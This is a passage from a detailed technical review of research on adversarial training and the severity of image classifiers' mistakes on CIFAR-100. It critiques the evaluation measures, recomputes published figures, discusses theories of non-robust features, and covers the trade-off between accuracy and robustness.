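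The abstract states the result more broadly, saying that the approach "performs better with respect to mistake severity" than ordinary and adversarial training. This is true of staged training when the test images are heavily attacked. On clean images, ordinary training led to less severe mistakes than every near-target version, including the staged one. Someone who works mostly with clean images would therefore get more severe mistakes, on average, by switching from ordinary to staged training.

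Ordinary networks' mistakes under attack are already fairly mild, which makes them hard to improve on. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) built attacked images with one network and tested them on another, using seven network designs. For 71% of the 289,244 attacked images that fooled a network, the new label was already among that network's five most likely classes for the original picture. The networks labeled about 85% of the attacked pictures of dogs and their relatives as another member of the dog family, whereas a random wrong class would fall in that family 13% of the time. For the cat family, the figures were 51% and 1%.

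Adversarially trained networks also tend to confuse similar classes. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on six datasets and counted how often they mistook each class for another under attack. Most confusions were between classes that look alike or share a superclass, such as cat and dog. On STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, the networks almost never confused dogs with trucks. The analysis covers only adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether their mistakes are more or less severe than those of ordinary networks.

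Ma and colleagues did make that comparison, a year before the near-target study, and their results only partly agree with it. They measured the within-superclass share for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
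|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

The CIFAR-10 shares are high because that dataset has only two superclasses, vehicles and animals. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made mistakes more severe, as in the near-target study. On CIFAR-100, the dataset that Abreu and colleagues used, it made them slightly less severe, with and without an attack.

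The size of the attack probably does not explain the disagreement. Ma and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8/255. If an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by that amount, the Euclidean length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2.0 that the near-target study singled out. But the two norms allow an attack to spread its changes over the pixels in different ways. Abreu and colleagues also trained their adversarial network at a budget of 1 and then attacked it with budgets up to twice as large, so some attacks were stronger than those used in training. Any of these differences might matter. So far, the finding that adversarial training makes mistakes more severe comes from one network in one set-up, and other measurements on the same dataset suggest the opposite.

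A second caution about the test is that raising the attack budget produces many more mistakes but not necessarily more severe ones. In the same table, the ordinary network's mistakes on CIFAR-100 were a little milder under attack than on clean images, while on CIFAR-10 they were more severe. Ma and colleagues concluded that once the network is going to be wrong anyway, an untargeted attack does little to move the mistake outside the superclass.

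### Mistakes on degraded photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish worst-case performance, measured with attacks, from average performance over common defects such as fog and motion blur, which are not designed to fool a particular network. They created test sets for average performance by applying artificial defects to existing photographs at five strengths, which they describe as running from negligible to "pulverizing".

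Abreu and colleagues used CIFAR-100-C, the version for CIFAR-100, with 19 types of defect. Fifteen are the benchmark's main types, which fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. The other four are extra types, one per group, that Hendrycks and Dietterich added so that researchers could tune their models without using the main test. The near-target study tested only three of its six networks here and scored them by the within-superclass share. The table shows on how many of the 19 types each network had the highest share:

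| Network | Lowest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 6 |
| Staged training | 8 | 9 |

Staged training scored best on the 19 types together at every strength except the lowest, but results varied among individual types. The paper shows three of them in detail. On one, ordinary training was best at all five strengths. On another, ordinary training was best at low strength and staged training was best at high strength. On the third, staged training was best at every strength, with adversarial training close behind at the highest.

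At the highest strength, staged training also made less severe mistakes than ordinary training on 15 of the 19 types of degradation. Staged training came first on nine types, adversarial training on six and ordinary training on four, so the 15 must be the first two groups combined. The ordinary network therefore made the most severe mistakes of the three on the six types where adversarial training came first. This is another sign that the poor result of adversarial training under attack does not carry over to every kind of degraded image.

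If the two networks were equally good and each type of defect were a separate coin toss, a network chosen in advance would win on 15 or more of the 19 types about 1% of the time. At the lowest strength, staged training beat ordinary training on eight types and lost on 11, which looks like chance.

However, the 19 types provide less evidence than 19 independent tests would, because some of them are similar. Four add random noise to the pixels and five are forms of blur, and a network that copes well with one kind of blur will often cope well with another. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a lead of a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as a lead of ten points.

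The corruption test is still valuable because it differs from the conditions in which the researchers developed the method. A method designed in response to earlier results, as staged training was, can fit the quirks of one test. Success on blur and fog makes it less likely that this happened here. It is weaker evidence about how a robot would do in a real home. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) notes that these artificial defects do not cover all real-world variation. They also leave the objects unchanged, so they don't test how a robot would handle a new model of phone.

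### How extra mistakes can improve the score

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) described a flaw in averaging over mistakes a year before the near-target study. Suppose two models each label 100 pictures of buses, and use the small class tree from the first section. Model A labels 20 of the buses as oaks and the rest correctly. Model B labels the same 20 buses as oaks and another 20 as pickup trucks.

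| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 |
| Labeled "oak" (height 3) | 20 | 20 |
| Labeled "pickup truck" (height 1) | 0 | 20 |
| Mistake severity | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean path similarity of mistakes | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Within-superclass share | 0% | 50% |
| Hierarchical distance over all images | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Model B makes every mistake that model A makes and 20 more, so there is no reason to prefer it. But it scores better on all three measures that cover only mistakes, including the two that Abreu and colleagues used. The hierarchical distance over all images ranks the models correctly because it also counts the 20 images that only model A got right.

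Karthik and colleagues state the general condition. Let a model make *m* mistakes whose heights add up to *d*, and let a second model make the same mistakes plus *n* others whose heights add up to *d′*. Then

$$\frac{d + d'}{m + n} < \frac{d}{m} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{d'}{n} < \frac{d}{m}$$

Extra mistakes lower the average severity whenever they are milder than the old mistakes were on average, even if the model still makes all the old ones.

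This happened with real methods for reducing mistake severity. Karthik and colleagues tested two training methods from Bertinetto and colleagues' *Making Better Mistakes* on ImageNet photographs and on a set of plant and animal photographs. One of the methods, soft labels, gives part of the label's probability to classes near the true one. As the researchers spread that probability more widely, the average severity of the mistakes fell, but histograms showed that this was because the number of mild mistakes grew while the number of severe ones stayed about the same. When the researchers averaged severity over all images instead of only the mistakes, none of the earlier methods they tested was significantly better than ordinary training.

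There is a similar case on CIFAR-100. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and with widely spread soft labels, and scored them on a more detailed hierarchy with five levels above the fine classes:

| | Ordinary training | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 22.27% | 32.15% |
| Mistake severity | 2.35 | 2.21 |
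| Hierarchical distance over all images | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Images placed in the wrong group at the broadest level | 2.88% | 3.81% |

Soft labels scored best on mistake severity, but they added about 990 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The total height of all mistakes rose by about 1,860, an average of 1.9 per added mistake. Because this is below the old average of 2.35, the added mistakes lowered the score. The last row shows that the number of mistakes of the most severe kind rose by about a third, from 288 to 381. Their share of all mistakes fell from 12.9% to 11.9% because milder mistakes increased faster.

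Like soft labels, the split labels in near-target training teach the network to give probability to neighboring classes, so it would be unsurprising if they also made it confuse neighbors more often. A network that confused oaks with maples more often could score well on the within-superclass share while being no less likely to classify an oak as a bus.

### Could extra mistakes explain the near-target results?

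Abreu and colleagues report measures computed only over mistakes and give no accuracy figures, so readers can't check directly whether the flaw affected the results. But it could only do so if the model made extra mistakes, and some test conditions leave more room for those than others.

An ordinary network usually misclassifies nearly every image under a heavy PGD attack, with a budget between 1.5 and 2.0. If that happened here, the network with staged training could not have made many more mistakes than the one with ordinary training. Its milder mistakes would then be a real improvement, and they would also lower the average severity over all images. The lack of accuracy figures therefore probably weakens the study's main positive result less than it might seem to.

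For adversarial training, the choice of measure could reverse the ranking under attack. Take some invented but plausible numbers. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and keeps 37% of its mistakes in the right superclass, and the adversarially trained one gets 70% wrong and keeps only 30% in the right superclass. In CIFAR-100's two-level hierarchy, the average height of a mistake is 2 minus the share, so the hierarchical distance over all images is

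$$D = e\,(2 - s)$$

where *e* is the error rate and *s* the within-superclass share. This gives 1 × 1.63 = 1.63 for the ordinary network and 0.7 × 1.70 = 1.19 for the adversarially trained one. The second network's mistakes are more severe on average, but it makes so many fewer that it does less total damage. It would also send fewer images to the wrong superclass, 49% instead of 63%. "Considerably worse mistakes" under attack is therefore compatible with adversarial training being the safer choice there. On clean images, the conclusion is more secure. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so if its clean mistakes were also more severe, the network was worse on both counts.

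The flaw could matter most on the degraded photographs, because a network can still get many of them right. Suppose an ordinary network is wrong on 50% of the blurred images and keeps 35% of its mistakes in the right superclass, and staged training raises this share to 40%. If the error rate also rises to 51.6%, the hierarchical distance over all images is unchanged. A plot of the within-superclass share would not show this small loss of accuracy.

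That calculation treats a mistake outside the superclass as twice as bad as one inside it. A user might instead count only the severe mistakes. The fraction of images that land in the wrong superclass is *e*(1 − *s*), and staged training would still produce fewer of these mistakes until its error rate passed 54.2%. The answer thus depends on how often each network was wrong and how much worse a severe mistake is than a mild one, neither of which the paper gives.

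Staged training may equally have improved accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defense attackers had already learned to bypass still made networks much more stable under common perturbations such as noise and blur. If staged training had a similar benefit, its network's mistakes on the degraded photographs were fewer as well as milder, and the within-superclass share understates how much it helped.

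Severity is also hard to compare between two networks that make equally many mistakes. As Karthik and colleagues point out, each network is scored only on the images it gets wrong, and these differ from one network to another. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2023), in *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, suggest a related explanation for a pattern in their own later experiments. They propose that a network under weak attack errs only on difficult pictures with unusual or misleading features, and that under stronger attack it starts to err on typical ones. If so, severity changes from clean to heavily attacked images partly because different pictures enter the average. A misleading picture, such as an insect on a flower, may lead any network to make a severe mistake, however it was trained.

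Garg and colleagues object that averaging over all images mostly rewards accuracy, since every correct answer adds a zero, and reveals little about the mistakes themselves. The average can also reward a useless strategy if the hierarchy is lopsided. In *InformedXRD* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing the symmetry of crystals from X-ray measurements, always naming the most frequent symmetry group gave a lower average distance than any of the trained models, because that group is close to many others in the hierarchy. This strategy would do badly on CIFAR-100, where the groups are equal in size and always answering "oak" would give a distance of 1.94 out of a possible 2.

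Comparing methods at equal accuracy avoids both objections. Garg and colleagues' training method had the same 22.27% error rate on CIFAR-100 as ordinary training, but a severity of 2.24 instead of 2.35. Since the number of mistakes did not change, extra mild ones cannot explain the difference. *H²EDL* also compares aircraft classifiers at equal accuracy. The near-target study has no such comparison.

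### One network of each kind

All the near-target results come from one dataset and one network design, and the paper describes no repeated training runs. The starting weights, the order of the images, the crops and, in this method, the targets are chosen at random, so two networks trained in the same way can differ in the severity of their mistakes. Garg and colleagues trained every network three times for this reason. The standard deviation of mistake severity between runs was 0.024 for ordinary training and 0.037 for the widely spread soft labels, so the gap of 0.14 between the two methods was well beyond the usual variation. Without such figures, it is unclear whether the gap between staged and ordinary training is too.

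The limited number of test images also adds some uncertainty. If a network is wrong on 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 35% of those mistakes stay in the right superclass, the standard error of that share is about one percentage point. If it is wrong on nearly all 10,000, the standard error is about half a point. The 1.9-point gap that Ma and colleagues found between adversarial and ordinary training on clean CIFAR-100 images could therefore be noise. Their 2.3-point gap under attack is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but differences between training runs could still account for it.

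Repeated runs would also change what can be concluded from the 15 wins out of 19 on degraded photographs. All 19 comparisons involve the same two networks, so if the staged network happened to turn out well, it would have an advantage on many types of defect at once. The count is evidence that this staged network made milder mistakes than this ordinary one, but a single pair of networks is limited evidence that staged training tends to have that effect.

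No independent replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest successor is a 2023 paper by Abreu and colleagues, which uses the same network design and also scores mistakes under untargeted ℓ2 attacks. But it trains on computer-generated hybrids of two classes instead of attacks, and it covers only 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes, in artificial groups. It includes neither a staged network nor an adversarially trained one, so it does not test the 2022 ranking.

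The 2023 paper supplies the figures missing from the earlier one. Alongside the severity of mistakes, Abreu and colleagues plotted the accuracy on fine classes and the percentage of all images placed in the correct group. The networks trained on hybrids improved on both under every level of attack, so extra mild mistakes cannot explain their better severity scores. The same two curves for the six networks of 2022 would show whether staged training also improves both measures.

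## Why did it work only with a final phase of ordinary training?

Staged training differed from the split-label version only in its last 100 epochs, but under heavy attack, only staged training led to milder mistakes than ordinary training. Abreu and colleagues attribute the difference to non-robust features, an idea from a 2019 theory of why adversarial examples exist.

### Robust and non-robust features

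Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Take a task with two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change to the image:

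$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images but not under attack. Suppose a feature that responds to large wheels has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label, and an attacker can lower this by 0.3. The remaining 0.5 still helps, so this feature is robust. A feature that responds to a faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.6, which the attacker can lower by 0.9. Its agreement is then −0.3, so on average it points to the wrong class.

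Ordinary training teaches the network to use both features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the texture, because the attacker keeps reversing that feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are real patterns in the data. They used an ordinary network to attack each CIFAR-10 training image toward a randomly chosen class, then gave the image that class as its label. To a person, the dataset looks mislabeled. A new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a stricter version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026)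 repeats both experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirms that a network can learn from non-robust features alone.

Abreu and colleagues report that networks unable to use these patterns, which people don't notice, make mistakes that look less human. They call the opposite assumption intuitive, since such a network should have to rely on what people do see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 study of ImageNet networks, also cautions against that assumption. It finds that networks built to resist attacks can still categorize images in ways that differ markedly from human judgments. The study used ready-made networks that differed in many aspects of their training, so the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training widened or narrowed the gap.

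### Two hypotheses

Abreu and colleagues offer two explanations. According to the alignment hypothesis, the near-target phase makes the non-robust features of similar classes more alike, so when blur or an attack destroys the robust features of a bus, the network relies on non-robust ones that now suggest a truck. According to the natural-meaning hypothesis, non-robust features carry information about meaning even without that phase, and a network that loses them makes worse mistakes.

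The natural meaning hypothesis would explain why ordinary training led to milder mistakes than adversarial training. But both networks were free to use non-robust features by the end, so it would not explain why staged training beat ordinary training under heavy attack. The alignment hypothesis would explain that second result, and both hypotheses could be true.

The split label could plausibly produce alignment, although Abreu and colleagues do not describe this mechanism. In the relabeling experiment, networks learned to treat a faint pattern as evidence for class *t* because they were trained on images attacked toward *t* and labeled *t*. The near-target phase partly does the same, since it trains the network on a bus attacked toward "pickup truck" with a label that is half "pickup truck". The comparison is loose, because Ilyas and colleagues took small perturbations from a fixed, ordinary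 network, whereas in near-target training the network generates attacks against itself, and some of the changes are large enough to see.

The same mechanism casts doubt on a premise of both hypotheses, that the near-target networks could use only robust features before the final phase. With split labels, a network that could not detect the target would do best by giving 0.5 to "bus" and 0.1 to each of its five neighbors, for an average loss of 1.50. A network that detects the target can give 0.5 each to "bus" and the target, for a loss of 0.69. Training therefore rewards the network for responding to the attack, up to a point. The study gives no accuracy under attack for the split-label network, so it is unclear how robust that network was.

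### Do non-robust features carry meaning?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that non-robust features have natural meaning. It suggests that many of these features respond to small pieces of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than only to dataset artifacts unrelated to the animal.

To test this, they trained a network on relabeled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the network had learned only artifacts, it should have done no better than chance.

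| Test images rebuilt from robust networks | Chance | Random wrong labels in training | Consistent wrong labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21% to 23% | 11% to 14% |
| ImageNet-9 (nine animal classes) | 11% | 24% to 31% | 22% to 24% |

The last column is the stricter test, because any robust features the network picked up would count against it. The two kinds of feature overlap clearly on ImageNet-9 and slightly on CIFAR-10. This overlap makes natural meaning more plausible, since a tiger also has whiskers. But Springer and colleagues measured how often the network was right, not whether its wrong answers were close in meaning.

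Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attack made for one network often fools another because both have learned similar non-robust features. If they are right, the transferred attacks that Ozbulak and colleagues studied show which wrong answers result from changing those features. For dogs, the wrong answer was usually another member of the dog family. A simpler possibility is that an attack just weakens the evidence for the correct class until the network picks the runner-up, which is often a similar class.

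Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, trained one network on mainly robust features and another on mainly non-robust ones. Accuracy varied between classes in both networks, and the researchers concluded that the type of feature had little influence on which classes were hard. They attributed low accuracy partly to resemblance between classes, such as cats and dogs. These findings would fit with similar classes sharing both kinds of feature, but the evidence is indirect.

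*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) suggests that non-robust features have little meaning outside training with class labels, where they serve as shortcuts. It tests them with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Robust features worked nearly as well as natural images in these tests, while non-robust features were hardly usable. The near-target networks were trained with class labels, however, so the shortcuts could still affect which mistakes those networks make.

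A newer theory starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attack works by changing many features whose only relation to its real target is that they overlap with it. Such an attack would not be especially likely to make the network classify a bus as a truck. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in artificial settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but presents this as a complement to explanations based on the data. Ilyas and colleagues likewise accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. The changes an attack makes could therefore have natural meaning in some cases but not others.

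### Where robust networks' errors land

If non-robust features keep mistakes mild, networks trained to avoid those features should make more severe mistakes. Two studies from 2021 seem to show the reverse. Tian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks mostly confuse classes within the same superclass, but did not compare these networks with ordinary ones. Bai, Yan and colleagues made that comparison in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*.

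Bai and colleagues removed the nonlinear parts of each network, leaving one list of pixel weights per class, and measured how similar these lists were. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the lists for two animals or two vehicles were very similar, while those for an animal and a vehicle were nearly opposite. This pattern was much less clear in ordinary networks. In the complete networks, the average features of related classes were also closer together after adversarial training.

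Bai and colleagues also tested whether this structure helps with unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the fine classes in four CIFAR-100 superclasses, then tested how well the networks identified the superclass of images from fine classes left out of training. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 was right 82.5% of the time and an ordinary one 80.8%, even though the ordinary network was three points better on familiar classes. For DenseNet-121, the figures were 81.0% and 77.3%. Robust features therefore seem to carry information about superclasses.

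Their results under attack are harder to interpret. Under attack, the adversarially trained network often mistook one animal for another but almost never mistook a vehicle for an animal. However, the chart shows how often each confusion happens, not its share of all mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, attacks made the ordinary network put 20.3% of all images in the wrong superclass, compared with 12.6% for the adversarially trained network. But the adversarially trained network also made about half as many mistakes overall, and a smaller share of its mistakes stayed in the correct superclass (75.9%, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary network).

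### Conflicting figures for CIFAR-100

Ma and colleagues' within-superclass shares for CIFAR-100 appeared to contradict the near-target study, but their accuracy table implies that adversarial training did make the average mistake more severe.

A correct fine class is always in the correct superclass. Subtracting fine accuracy from superclass accuracy therefore leaves the images that a network got wrong but kept in the right superclass. Dividing by the error rate gives the share:

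$$s = \frac{\text{superclass accuracy} - \text{fine accuracy}}{1 - \text{fine accuracy}}$$

For the adversarially trained network, this is (37.80 − 21.36)/(100 − 21.36) = 16.44/78.64, or 20.9%. The same calculation for all four networks under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255 gives:

| Training | Fine accuracy | Superclass accuracy | Calculated share | Share given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
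| Ordinary | 0.01% | 24.89% | 24.9% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial | 21.36% | 37.80% | 20.9% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 26.69% | 41.47% | 20.2% | 38.2% |
| Far-target | 17.19% | 41.30% | 29.1% | not given |

The order changes on clean images too, where the calculated shares are 34.9% for ordinary training and 27.0% for adversarial training.

The appendix offers no explanation, but its other results support the calculated figures. Adversarial training also lowers the share on CIFAR-10, where the two kinds of table agree to within half a point for these two networks under attack. The share also falls from 65.5% to 61.4% on a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, and from 31.7% to 27.4% on the full dataset under ℓ2 attacks. According to the main text, nearly 25% of the ordinary network's mistakes under attack stay in the correct superclass, which matches 24.9%, not 36.8%.

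The accuracy table lists the same results for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 in almost every row, probably because someone copied one column into the other. Longer attacks at 8/255 gave nearly the same accuracies, so the figures used here appear to be for 8/255.

The published shares for CIFAR-100 are therefore probably wrong. Going by the calculated figures, Ma and colleagues agree with Abreu and colleagues that adversarial training makes the average mistake more severe, both on clean images and under attack. The four-point gap under attack is about six times the sampling error, but it comes from only one network of each kind.

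### Milder mistakes without a final phase

The far-target network had no phase of ordinary training. Under the attack in the table, its mistakes were still milder than the ordinary network's, with 29.1% of them staying in the correct superclass compared with 24.9%. It also put fewer images in the wrong superclass than the adversarially trained network did (58.7% compared with 62.2%), but this advantage disappears when the attacker tries every class outside the superclass. The gradient argument predicts this pattern, because a network trained to resist attacks toward distant classes should make fewer distant mistakes.

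The advantage was smaller in the ℓ2 experiments, which are closer to the near-target study. With a budget of 0.5, far-target and ordinary training had almost the same share, 31.6% and 31.7%. Far-target training put slightly more images in the wrong superclass than adversarial training did, 46.9% compared with 46.2%. Its share was higher than adversarial training's because it made more mild mistakes, the flaw that Karthik and colleagues warned about. On clean images, ordinary training had the highest share in both sets of experiments.

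If these figures hold up, a network doesn't always need a final phase of ordinary training to make milder mistakes under attack than an ordinarily trained one. The choice of target may matter as well. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, instead changed the order of learning, using a version of adversarial training that introduces the levels of a class hierarchy gradually. On iNaturalist-H, a large hierarchical dataset, they report that their hierarchical defenses reduced the severity of mistakes under attack by 0.17 on average.

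How similar the classes are also affects how easily a network's prediction changes. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added five or ten classes to a ten-class image dataset, choosing classes that were either close in meaning to the original ones or distant from them. They made small changes to the input of an image generator and checked whether a classifier gave the new picture a different label. Predictions were generally more stable when the added classes were distant. This held for an ordinary classifier and for one that first identifies named attributes and uses them to choose a class.

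Zhang and colleagues did not examine which wrong classes the networks chose, and they note that tests on generated images do not replace attacks on pixels. Still, their finding suggests that alignment may have a side effect. If near-target training makes buses and trucks more alike inside the network, the network may also switch between them more easily.

### Simpler explanations and how to test them

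Staged training differs from the networks it beat in several ways unrelated to non-robust features. It ran for 300 epochs, while the ordinary network ran for 200. The extra epochs could explain some of its advantage over ordinary training, but not its advantage over the split-label version, which also ran for 300.

The final phase was also the only time any near-target network trained on unaltered images with a single correct label. That alone might have improved its mistakes. The split label could also have had a lasting effect, even without any attack, by teaching the network early which classes are neighbors. Or adversarial training might be good preparation for ordinary training, whatever the attacks aim at.

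Abreu and colleagues ran none of the controls that would separate these possibilities:

| Possible explanation | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More training | 300 epochs of ordinary training | matches staged training |
| Contact with unaltered images | 300 epochs with attacked and unaltered images mixed two to one, using the staged labels for each | matches staged training |
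| Split labels alone | 200 epochs on unaltered images with labels split between neighbors, then 100 ordinary epochs | matches staged training |
| Any adversarial preparation | 200 epochs of untargeted adversarial training, then 100 ordinary epochs | matches staged training |
| Targets close in meaning | staged training with targets drawn from all 99 wrong classes | does worse than staged training |

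The last control matters most for the claim that semantic knowledge helped. If random targets worked just as well, the benefit would come from the attacks, the soft labels or the schedule, and WordNet would have contributed nothing. Far-target training followed by 100 ordinary epochs would be another useful control, since far targets did well in Ma and colleagues' experiments even without the final phase.

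These runs would still not show whether non-robust features are involved. The relabeling method of Ilyas and colleagues could test that directly. A researcher would use the staged network to attack CIFAR-100 images toward random classes, relabel the images with those classes, and train a new network on them. The new network would learn mainly from the staged network's non-robust features. The researcher would then repeat this with an ordinary network and compare the two new networks' mistakes on clean images, ideally at similar accuracy. If the alignment explanation is right, the network that learned from the staged network should make milder mistakes. If the natural meaning explanation is right, even the network that learned from the ordinary one should make well over 4% of its mistakes, the chance level, within the correct superclass.

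## What does it cost in clean accuracy and computation?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and it takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. Near-target training takes as long as untargeted training, but Abreu and colleagues published no accuracy figures, so its trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from far-target training, which lost a little over half as much clean accuracy as untargeted training did.

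### Why robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the loss of clean accuracy with a small artificial task. The label *y* is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other *d* features are weak, and each is a random number with mean η*y* and variance 1.

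With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single faint feature predicts the label barely better than chance. The average of all 10,000 faint features has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of the average to −0.03*y*, and its sign then matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature.

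A classifier that uses the average is therefore 99.9% accurate on clean data and 0.1% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both. Adversarial training leads to the second classifier and so loses almost five percentage points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this tradeoff in this task. One with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% can be at most 76% accurate. More training data would not help, because the tradeoff comes from the data distribution.

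The trade-off may be less strict for real photographs, but Tsipras and colleagues also found it in experiments. When they trained on full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the training attacks got stronger, even if each batch also contained unaltered images. With very few training images, adversarial training could instead raise clean accuracy, mainly on handwritten digits, because the attacks then worked as extra training data.

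Adversarially trained networks also memorize less. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, while one trained on ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1 classified 86.0% correctly. Their clean test accuracies were 95.3% and 81.6%. A network that memorizes less ignores some wrong labels, but it may also fail to learn unusual training images and then misclassify test images that resemble them.

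### TRADES makes the trade-off adjustable

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error *R*<sub>nat</sub> counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error *R*<sub>bdy</sub> counts inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

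Points on a line can illustrate the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Suppose the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can move every point into the next stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points with or without an attack, so it is more robust, but only because its answer never changes.

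Their training method, TRADES, lowers both kinds of error together. For many classes, its loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities on the clean and attacked images, which is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts.

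Suppose a network gives a clean bus picture probabilities of 0.70 for "bus", 0.20 for "pickup truck" and 0.10 for "oak", and an attack changes these to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The cross-entropy on the clean picture is 0.36, and the penalty is β times the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0.54. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.90 and the penalty makes up 60% of it. With β = 9, the total is 5.21 and the penalty makes up 93%. The true label doesn't appear in the penalty, so a network could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same probabilities, and a large β moves training in that direction.

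Ma and colleagues varied β for a small network, a ResNet10, on CIFAR-10. These are five of their ten settings:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.6% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 42.5% |
| 9 | 75.6% | 45.4% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 44.8% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by 17.9 points. Going from 3 to 9 lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2.9, and beyond 9 both accuracies fall. A clean accuracy reported for "adversarial training" therefore means little unless the strength of the training is also reported.

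### The size of the cost in 2026

Papers on robust networks usually leave out the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected that figure for robust models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The table covers only models for which he found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture:

| Benchmark and attack budget | Models | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Range |
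|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | −0.4 to 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |

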